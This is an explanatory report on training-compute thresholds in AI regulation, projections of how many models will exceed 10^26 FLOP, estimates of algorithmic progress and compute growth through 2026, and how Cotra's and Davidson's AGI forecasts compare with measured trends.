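| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, plus $500 million in revenue for most duties | The developer must publish its safety protocols and risk assessments and report critical safety incidents to the state |

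SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, though National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) notes that some provisions start later. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, New York allows 72 hours to report an incident, while California's deadline depends on how serious the incident is. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* warns that the federal government might challenge some state AI laws under a later executive order.

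Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model is above the EU threshold but below California's. Kimi K2 is below both, even though it has more parameters.

Federal law sets no such threshold. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* says that the federal government does not regulate the development of the most advanced models. A June 2026 executive order on advanced AI called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to top models. Public accounts do not make clear whether the framework selects models by compute or by capability. In November 2026, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials would not disclose details.

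The day after the White House issued the order, a leading AI developer published its own proposal for federal rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Under the proposal, Congress would write the main state laws into federal law and then stop states from making their own. A federal centre would evaluate advanced models and measure how far AI was improving itself. This last measurement would be of what AI can do, regardless of how much compute its developer used.

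### How many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected how many "notable" models such thresholds would cover. A model can qualify as notable in several ways, such as by achieving a state-of-the-art result or having more than a million monthly users.

Epoch AI first projects the compute of each year's largest training run by multiplying hardware spending by computing speed per dollar and by the length of the run. In the median scenario, spending grows threefold a year, speed per dollar 1.3-fold and run length 1.13-fold. Together these give growth of about 4.4-fold a year, close to the 4.6-fold trend that Epoch AI uses. Epoch AI then estimates how many notable models developers will release and how much compute each will use relative to the largest, and counts those above the threshold.

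Epoch AI varied three of its six inputs between scenarios:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the largest training run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Computing speed per dollar | Grows 1.3-fold a year | Same | Same |
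| Length of the largest run | 100 days, growing 13% a year at first | Same | Same |
| Distribution of compute among models | Based on 2010 to 2024 | Same | Same |
| **Total models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030** | **61** | **235** | **528** |

By 2030, 10^26 FLOP would be an average amount of compute for a notable model. The total therefore depends more on how many models developers train than on how much they spend on the largest one. Epoch AI also checked whether there would be enough electricity. It estimated that training all the models in the median scenario would take about 50 gigawatts in 2030, half of what it expected AI to use worldwide. The aggressive scenario would take about 700 gigawatts, which Epoch AI considered possible but unlikely.

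The early evidence suggests that the median projection was too high. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*, calculated that the largest models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold a year. xAI's Grok-3, the first model known to pass that threshold, came out in February 2025. The median projection was about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027. The projections for 2027 in the other two scenarios were 10 and 80.

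Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of the largest models includes 33 that were probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Only two have estimates above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. In July 2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. Three known models therefore have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. The Carnegie Endowment similarly reported in October 2025 that outside analysts believed only a few models had passed that threshold.

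The true number could be higher, because developers often keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI's list gives no estimate for some leading models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. It puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below California's threshold, while the editorial *AI in 2025* puts it at 4 × 10^26, above the threshold. The list is also too old to test the projection of 30 models by the start of 2027.

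A shortage of chips is one reason to think the number really did grow more slowly. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months in 2025, when the company needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Josh You did not expect another run of that size for the main stage of training until 2027.

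Even a slower increase would give regulators many more models to supervise. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI suggests that governments either expand their capacity to regulate or let the threshold rise. If a threshold of 10^26 FLOP set in 2025 rose 4.6-fold a year, in step with the largest training runs, it would reach about 2 × 10^29 by 2030. A law could instead cover any model trained with more than a tenth of the compute used for the largest model. In the median scenario, it would cover only 11 of the models released in 2030.

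### RAND's reassessment triggers

In a 2026 RAND study, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than plan around a single date. They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions. A minister who knows only that AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving by some year cannot judge whether a particular policy would change that chance. It would be more useful to know how the date would shift if investment fell or countries reached a diplomatic agreement.

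They recommend deciding in advance which events should make a government revise its plans, such as AI completing, without human help, software projects that take several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Either event would cast doubt on scenarios in which AGI is still far off. Neither depends on how many FLOP a developer has used.

The right evidence also depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues would base safety and security measures on what AI can do and whether that changes an existing risk, for instance by helping attackers more than defenders in cybersecurity. Policies for workers could respond to job losses and productivity gains as they appear. Investment in innovation should continue regardless of the forecasts.

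Governments would have trouble observing the second trigger. AI companies are best placed to know how much of their research AI does, but a company that is the only one to reveal this may help its competitors or attract regulation. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies agree on common measurements, perhaps with government help. They also warn that annual reviews would be too slow if AGI arrives in the late 2020s.

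### Compute triggers and capability triggers

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that it can apply before a model exists. A developer has to plan the model's size, the amount of data and the number of chips, and can calculate the training compute from those plans. The AI Act relies on such calculations when it requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. A capability test needs a model that is at least partly trained, so by the time testers find a dangerous ability, the developer's staff may already be using the model, or someone may have stolen it.

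Compute is also simpler to define than capability. Once regulators have settled which stages of training to count, a developer can add up the operations from its own records. Estimating the total is much harder for outsiders, as the two estimates for GPT-4.5 show, but a regulator can demand the records. Capability tests are easier to dispute. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading tests often stop distinguishing between the best models within two years, and the answers sometimes end up in the training data.

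The case for capability triggers is that people care about what AI can do, and the compute needed to do it keeps falling. Epoch AI cites estimates that algorithms become between 1.8 and 5.3 times as efficient each year. At those rates, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2025 would take between 2 × 10^22 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2030, which is below both the EU's and California's thresholds. A fixed threshold could therefore miss a dangerous new model while covering hundreds that are well behind the best. Raising the threshold to cover fewer models would exempt even more capable ones. Training compute also leaves out gains from letting a finished model work longer on each answer.

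A law can combine compute and capability triggers by using compute to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide what the developer must do next. The European Commission's power to add models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP helps cover capable models below the threshold, provided that someone notices them. Planners can rely more on capability triggers than regulators can, because a government revising its AGI forecast can wait to see what a model does once it exists, while a rule meant to make a training run safer has to apply before the run begins.

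## What training compute measures, and whether it will keep growing, 2024 to 2026

Legal thresholds and AGI forecasts are both based on using a model's training compute as a guide to what it can do. Training compute became a less reliable guide in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

### Reasoning models

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, and in post-training, they turn it into a useful assistant. For a reasoning model, post-training includes a lot of reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding, a program checks the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make successful lines of reasoning more likely.

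Before the new post-training methods, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). With the new methods, tripling post-training compute improved performance at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost far less because developers started from so little. Epoch AI estimates that a developer could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old post-training. The saving is approximate and varies by benchmark.

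OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet did better at many useful tasks such as coding. Earlier generations of GPT had each taken about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer reports that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI found large benchmark gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as it had from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

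The comparison with GPT-4.5 relies on estimates, because OpenAI published neither figure. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed, that would be 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. This range suggests that the 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of large models was too low.

OpenAI could in principle have given a model as large as GPT-4.5 the same post-training. But reinforcement learning requires a lot of testing, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and it needs problems and programs to check the answers, which take time to prepare. OpenAI was also in a hurry because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding.

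Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be an exception. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute used for reasoning training tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training in eight months, and further increases would then make the whole training run much larger. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that some AI companies acknowledged in early 2025 that they could keep up this pace for only one or two years. The saving from reasoning training therefore looks like a one-time factor of about ten, after which further gains would again require much more compute.

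### Compute at the time of use

Reasoning models also use more inference compute, since they may write thousands of tokens before answering. Their test scores therefore depend on how long they run as well as on training compute.

Undisclosed training compute has become harder to estimate. Epoch AI had often estimated it from test scores, by fitting a curve to models with known training compute and reading off the compute that matched a new model's score. In tests on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models such as o1, whose high scores may come from longer thinking.

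A training compute threshold is also incomplete unless the forecaster states how much inference compute the model may use. The supply of inference compute grows at its own rate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold figure comes from an index that also counts memory and communication between chips, which FLOP/s leaves out.

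Another difficulty is deciding which computation to count as training. Developers often use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, or train the smaller model to imitate the large one directly, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities and took 3 per cent of the compute used to train the original. If a forecaster counts only the small model's own training, distillation looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency. But someone must train the large model first, so the gain does not help a developer trying to build the world's most capable model.

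### Final runs and research compute

In forecasts and databases, training compute normally means the compute used in the final run, which produces the released model. Companies use much more compute to get to that point, because they also test ideas at small scale, generate data and train models that they never release.

Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI, and the research spending that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they went public. They then estimated the compute used to train each company's released models and converted it to dollars using likely chip speeds and rental prices.

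| Company | Period | Spending on research and training compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is the least certain because about 40 per cent of its training cost comes from a single video model, which might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. All the shares measure spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

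GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop, because OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A forecaster who looked only at final runs would have seen compute fall, even though the total used to develop the model probably rose.

A company that uses a tenth of its research compute for final training runs could also enlarge them without buying more chips. Raising the share to half would make those runs five times as large, which is about one year's growth at the recent rate. The company could do this only once, and it would have less compute left for experiments to decide what to train.

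### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho reviewed the evidence on gains in algorithmic efficiency and described two ways to estimate them. Ho led the 2024 study that found a roughly threefold gain per year.

The simpler way is to choose a narrow range of test scores, find the models within it, and measure how quickly the training compute needed to reach it falls. Usually only a few models qualify, and a single pair can give an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, the gain over a year would be 5^12, or 240-millionfold.

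The other way is to fit a statistical model that relates scores to compute and release date. This uses more of the data but requires more assumptions. Anson Ho's study assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into one ability scale and applied both approaches to it. In *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, Aaron Scher argued for a much higher rate than most, although Epoch AI lists his overall guess as 20× per year. The table also includes an estimate from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which used METR's time horizon instead of ordinary test scores.

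| Estimate | Annual gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison of models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, overall guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Anson Ho, overall guess in 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

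The lower estimates agree less than they seem to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that three sources put the gain at about three- or fourfold a year: Ho's 2024 study, a guess by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and *The Price of Progress* (2025). But *The Price of Progress* measured how quickly it becomes cheaper to run a model at a given level, which can happen without any saving in training.

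### Why the estimates vary with task and scale

Part of the variation comes from the choice of tests. Developers increasingly choose or generate training data for the tasks they want a model to do well, so efficiency may rise quickly on popular benchmarks and slowly elsewhere. Early reasoning models gave roughly a tenfold gain on difficult science and mathematics questions, but nobody has a comparable figure for most kinds of work. Anson Ho suspects that better data accounts for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress.

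The gain also depends on how much compute the developer uses. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* investigated this by training small models with old and new methods. Most of the innovations it tested saved less than half the compute, and together they gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped. The measured gain was far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023.

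The largest exception was the change from LSTMs, an older kind of network for text, to transformers, which all leading language models now use. Epoch AI reports that the transformer's advantage in these experiments was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If the advantage kept growing at the same pace, it would exceed 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP, even if no one invented anything new.

With more careful extrapolation, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, and the change from Kaplan's rule for model size to Hoffmann's contributed 3.7. Together they give a factor of about 1,300, or 88 per cent of the total in orders of magnitude. Both innovations help more at larger scales, so much of the progress that earlier studies attributed to the passage of time may have come from larger training runs.

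The largest LSTM runs, however, used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the conclusion about 10^23 FLOP requires extrapolating across six orders of magnitude. The study also did not test better data or post-training. It gives a good reason to doubt that algorithms improve at a fixed annual rate, but its estimates are very uncertain.

### What this does to a forecast in effective compute

Suppose that AGI is nine orders of magnitude away in effective compute, as in the first section's example, and that physical training compute grows fivefold a year. If algorithmic efficiency doubles each year, effective compute grows tenfold a year and AGI arrives in 9 years. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, AGI arrives in 5.3 years. If it grows fiftyfold, the top of his range, AGI arrives in 3.8 years.

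Uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress also affects the forecast's starting point. Cotra's and Davidson's thresholds assume 2020 algorithms. Six years of progress at threefold a year gives a 729-fold gain. At tenfold a year the gain is a millionfold, which puts the threshold about three orders of magnitude closer than the threefold rate does.

Forecasters usually multiply growth in physical compute by growth in efficiency as if the two were independent. If many efficiency gains come from larger training runs, a slowdown in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. The first section's figure of threefold growth if training runs stopped growing would then be too high.

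### How fast compute was growing in November 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest run with a published estimate is still Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI cautions that this figure relies on often vague public statements by xAI.

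If training compute kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest run in November 2026 would use about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Developers may have trained such a model without revealing how much compute it took. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, gives one person's guess that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The growth trend is well supported for 2020 to early 2025 and much less so afterwards.

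The hardware for a run of that size exists. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, it could perform about 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP in three months if its owner used the whole site for one model.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5-fold |
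| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold |
| Computing power of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5-fold |
| Length of the largest training runs, since 2020 | 1.4-fold |

Epoch AI found that the record for data centres doubles every seven months. Training compute has grown twice as fast as the output of new chips. Developers can sustain that difference for a while by training for longer and using a larger share of the world's chips.

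### Run length and money

A developer who trains for longer gets more computation from the same chips but has to start earlier, with worse chips and methods. Suppose a model must be ready on a certain date, algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold. Together they improve 4.05-fold, so a run that starts T years before the date achieves an amount proportional to

T / 4.05^T

This is largest when T = 1 / ln(4.05), which is 0.71 years or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives the same figure for the longest sensible training run, with a range of 6 to 14 months, and expects the largest runs to reach it around May 2027. The date could fall between August 2025 and September 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute slows from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers add chips faster. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the same formula gives a limit of 4.6 months,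 which some developers have already passed.

A lack of money has not stopped the growth in compute so far. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the hyperscalers, the companies that own the largest networks of data centres, expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026. In June 2026, five of them were on course, by the third quarter, to invest more than their businesses brought in, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so they increasingly depend on investors and lenders.

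Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined whether lenders would finance Anthropic's expansion. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Lenders then committed $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips for it and about $15.2 billion to build five data centres. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the chip loans if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of that $30 billion carries 5.75 per cent interest. Lenders charged 8.5 per cent on the remaining $4.5 billion of chip loans, which Broadcom did not guarantee.

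Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the first constraint on the leading developers. The evidence comes from one exceptionally fast-growing company whose suppliers were willing to share the risk. It shows that a developer can spend far more than its current revenue as long as lenders expect that revenue to grow. If lenders stopped expecting growth, developers would have to scale back much of their expansion.

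### Chips and power

The computing power of newly sold AI chips doubled every nine months from 2024 to late 2026. It grew faster in 2023, roughly sixfold, and Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown since then, though it isn't statistically significant. Factories can make more processors than they can turn into finished AI chips. In 2025, the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

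Developers also need chips to serve their customers. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for tokens in 2026 appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30 per cent that year. A company that turns customers away to train a larger model loses the revenue that pays for its next expansion.

AI computing uses tens of gigawatts of electricity worldwide, about as much as New York State. Developers struggle to get enough power in one place soon enough. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and training compute would grow almost thirtyfold in that time if it continued its recent trend, so a company has to commit to a site long before it knows what its next models will earn. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and forecast more than 10 for 2027.

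### The leading labs' share of world compute

A developer's compute can grow faster than the chip industry's output only until the developer uses most of that output. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent. The five developers with the most compute probably had less than half. The rest ran other companies' models, recommendation systems and AI for images, biology and robotics.

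In his illustration, the two companies start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, reaching about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent after five. If several developers grow this quickly, they use up the remaining share sooner.

After that, the largest developers can increase their compute only as fast as the world's supply grows. To keep quadrupling compute when a dollar buys 1.5 times as much each year, the industry would have to increase its spending 2.7-fold a year. From Josh You's suggested starting point of about $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and more than $7 trillion in 2029, which he thinks is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. He does not expect AI progress to stop otherwise, because companies would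 still add chips every year and use them better.

### How much a slowdown would delay

Whitfill and colleagues calculated how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. They start from the trends between 2019 and 2025, when time horizons doubled every seven months and compute grew exponentially.

In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. Efficiency follows the growth equation that *GATE* uses for software, with E, the compute available for experiments, as the only research input. A can therefore keep growing at a steady rate only if E keeps growing too. The growth rate of A settles at λ/φ, the returns to research, times the growth rate of E. If training and experimental compute grow together, the growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional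 to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon.

The result also requires that a given percentage increase in effective compute always lengthens the time horizon by a fixed percentage. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same methods. Models trained with ten times as much compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long. The relation was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. They call the evidence limited because it comes from only two families.

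The estimate of future compute is based on OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, reported in September 2025. In these projections, OpenAI's compute grows at nearly its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| Tasks of one week, 50% success | 2 years |
| Tasks of one month, 50% success | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
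| Tasks of one month, 80% success | 7 years |
| Tasks of one week, 50% success, if extra compute helps less and less | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the growth rate halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 would slip by one year, and one due at the start of 2032 would slip by four.

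Spending in 2026 does not test these dates, because the projected slowdown had not yet begun. The dates also depend on how fast time horizons were growing in 2025. The assumption that compute drives algorithmic progress matters more for the method. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent. They did not add AI researchers, and they acknowledge that their model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software ever faster on a fixed stock of chips.

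### Software progress without more compute

Suppose AGI requires nine more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and algorithms improve threefold a year. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, AGI is 7.7 years away. If compute growth slows to 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which the supply of new chips is growing, and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the wait becomes 10.3 years. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, the wait becomes 13.4 years. If AI takes over the research and speeds it up, as in many of Davidson's simulations, AGI could arrive in less than 7.7 years despite the slower compute growth.

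Progress since 2024 gives some support to the view that AI software can keep improving without much more compute. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, even though final training runs grew little in 2025. Anson Ho thinks better data explains this more easily than methods that depend on scale do. Researchers might be able to keep producing better data and reinforcement learning problems without larger training runs.

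But developers used more compute to make this progress. OpenAI's research spending nearly doubled in 2025, post-training grew rapidly, and the models used more computation to answer. Experiments may also need to be large. Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." If so, a million AI researchers with the same chips would lack the compute to find out which of their many ideas work.

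Estimates of the returns to software research do not settle whether software progress will accelerate. Many of them assume threefold annual progress, so a true rate of tenfold would raise them several times over and make an acceleration look much more likely. But the estimates would be too high if some of the gains attributed to researchers came from scaling up the transformer. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found the evidence for accelerating returns suggestive but very uncertain, and proposed experiments to improve it. For instance, researchers could be given different amounts of compute to see how much less they achieve with little of it.

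Economist Phil Trammell points to another possible limit in a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Even with millions of AI researchers, progress may depend on how well they can divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results.

After reviewing the evidence, Anson Ho considers a software-driven explosion less likely than he did before, mainly because of the need for compute. He still gives about a 15 per cent chance to something as extreme as five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year.

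## How the forecasts compare with what happened

The dates Cotra and Davidson gave for AGI are still in the future, but researchers can already check how fast compute has grown and algorithms have improved. Scott Alexander did this for Cotra's report in a February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten. He drew on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared the inputs of Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements and reran the model.

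### Assumed and measured growth

The table gives annual growth as a multiple. Cotra's rates are those she assumed from 2025 onwards. The measured figure for run length comes from Epoch AI's later trend estimates.

| | Cotra | Davidson's original settings | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.4 | 1.9 | About 2.5 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | Very slow growth | 1.35 to 1.6 |
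| Length of the run | Left out | Left out | 1.4 |
| Physical training compute | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.6 (Alexander), 4 to 5 (Crox) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3 |
| **Effective compute** | **2.5** | **2.5** | **10.7 (Alexander), about 12 (Crox)** |

The measured rows overlap, because a longer run also costs more. Growth in spending therefore already includes some of the growth in run length.

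Astral Codex Ten puts the assumed total growth at 3.6-fold a year, higher than the 2.5-fold in the table. The difference may reflect the years before 2025, when Cotra expected spending on a single training run to rise quickly to $1 billion. Alexander uses a gap to AGI of twelve orders of magnitude, and the compute this implies depends on the baseline. Starting from GPT-3, it is about 3 × 10^35 FLOP, between Cotra's median for the medium-horizon anchor and Davidson's best guess.

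| Annual growth in effective compute | Years to cover 12 orders of magnitude | Date, counting from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30 | About 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | 22 | About 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | 12 | About 2032 |

The slowest rate reproduces Cotra's 2020 forecast almost exactly. With the measured rate and the same threshold, the date moves forward by 18 years.

### Which assumption was wrong

Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress and calls Cotra and Davidson "pretty close" on spending and chip prices. If Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth in total, algorithms do account for most of the error, about three-quarters of the shortfall in orders of magnitude. This is less clear with the 2.5-fold baseline, where correcting only algorithmic progress would cut the wait from 30 years to 16, and correcting only physical compute would cut it to about 18.

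Cotra's forecast of spending still compares well with the alternatives. In 2022, the median superforecaster expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $480 million on final training runs that year. Even if OpenAI divided that money among several models, the superforecasters' estimate was probably far too low. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was much closer.

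Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress mainly because of the evidence available in 2020. Besides Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image recognition, she knew of only a 2013 review of six other fields, which suggested 13 to 36 months. These rates amount to gains of 1.3-fold to 1.9-fold a year, well below the threefold gain that researchers later measured for language models. She chose a slower rate than Hernandez and Brown's, but using theirs would have brought the 2050 date forward by only about six years.

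According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching a 2012 image classifier had become an easy task, and researchers had already made most of the available gains on it. The frontier of AI had much more room for improvement.

The threefold figure may be too low, since Epoch AI considers a gain of tenfold or more a year possible. If algorithms improved tenfold a year and physical compute grew 3.6-fold, effective compute would grow by twelve orders of magnitude in under eight years, by early 2028.

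### Running Davidson's model again

Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. Crox's results show that the measured growth rates explain only part of the change in the forecast, because he also lowered the threshold.

| Change to the model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None (interactive version) | 2040 |
| Measured growth rates | Late 2034 |
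| Lower threshold | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |
| Average of Crox's three scenarios, which include both changes | 2030 |

Crox estimated the new threshold from what AI could already do. He guessed that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 per cent of the tasks in AI research, with a plausible range of 1 to 10 per cent. He estimated that training them took about 10^27 effective FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. In Davidson's model, AI that can do all the tasks needs about six orders of magnitude more effective training compute than AI that can do 1 per cent of them. Starting from 2.5 per cent, the gap is a little over five orders of magnitude, which gives a threshold of 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^36.

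Crox acknowledged that the 2.5 per cent figure was hard to ground in evidence. It also affects the date more than the growth rates do. The lower threshold alone brings full automation forward by eight years, while faster growth brings it forward by five to six.

Davidson's model calculates software progress from research inputs, so Crox could not enter a threefold yearly gain directly. He kept Davidson's estimate that each doubling of inputs produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency, and raised the growth of inputs to 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. If inputs grew more slowly, the returns to research must have been higher, and AI researchers would speed up progress more than they do in Crox's version.

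He predicts full automation at the end of 2026 in his aggressive scenario, in 2027 or 2028 in his central one and around 2035 in his conservative one. The aggressive date has almost passed, and AI cannot yet do all economically valuable work.

### The threshold is still untested

Epoch AI measures how much compute developers have and how quickly that amount grows, which are A and g in the waiting-time formula. These measurements don't directly tell us R, the amount that AGI requires, because no developer has built AGI and recorded how much compute it took. A forecaster can correct Cotra's growth rates and get a date around 2032, but the correction isn't evidence that her threshold is right.

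The failure to reach AGI so far is some evidence that R is higher than the compute developers have already used. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, Grok 4's training run, the largest known, was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP in Cotra's units. That exceeds the median of her lifetime anchor, 10^28, and the run did not produce transformative AI, but she had given that anchor a weight of only 5 per cent. If algorithms have improved tenfold a year, the run was equivalent to 5 × 10^31 FLOP, which also exceeds the median of her short-horizon anchor. Researchers have not settled the rate of improvement, so it is unclear whether the run counts as evidence against the short-horizon anchor.

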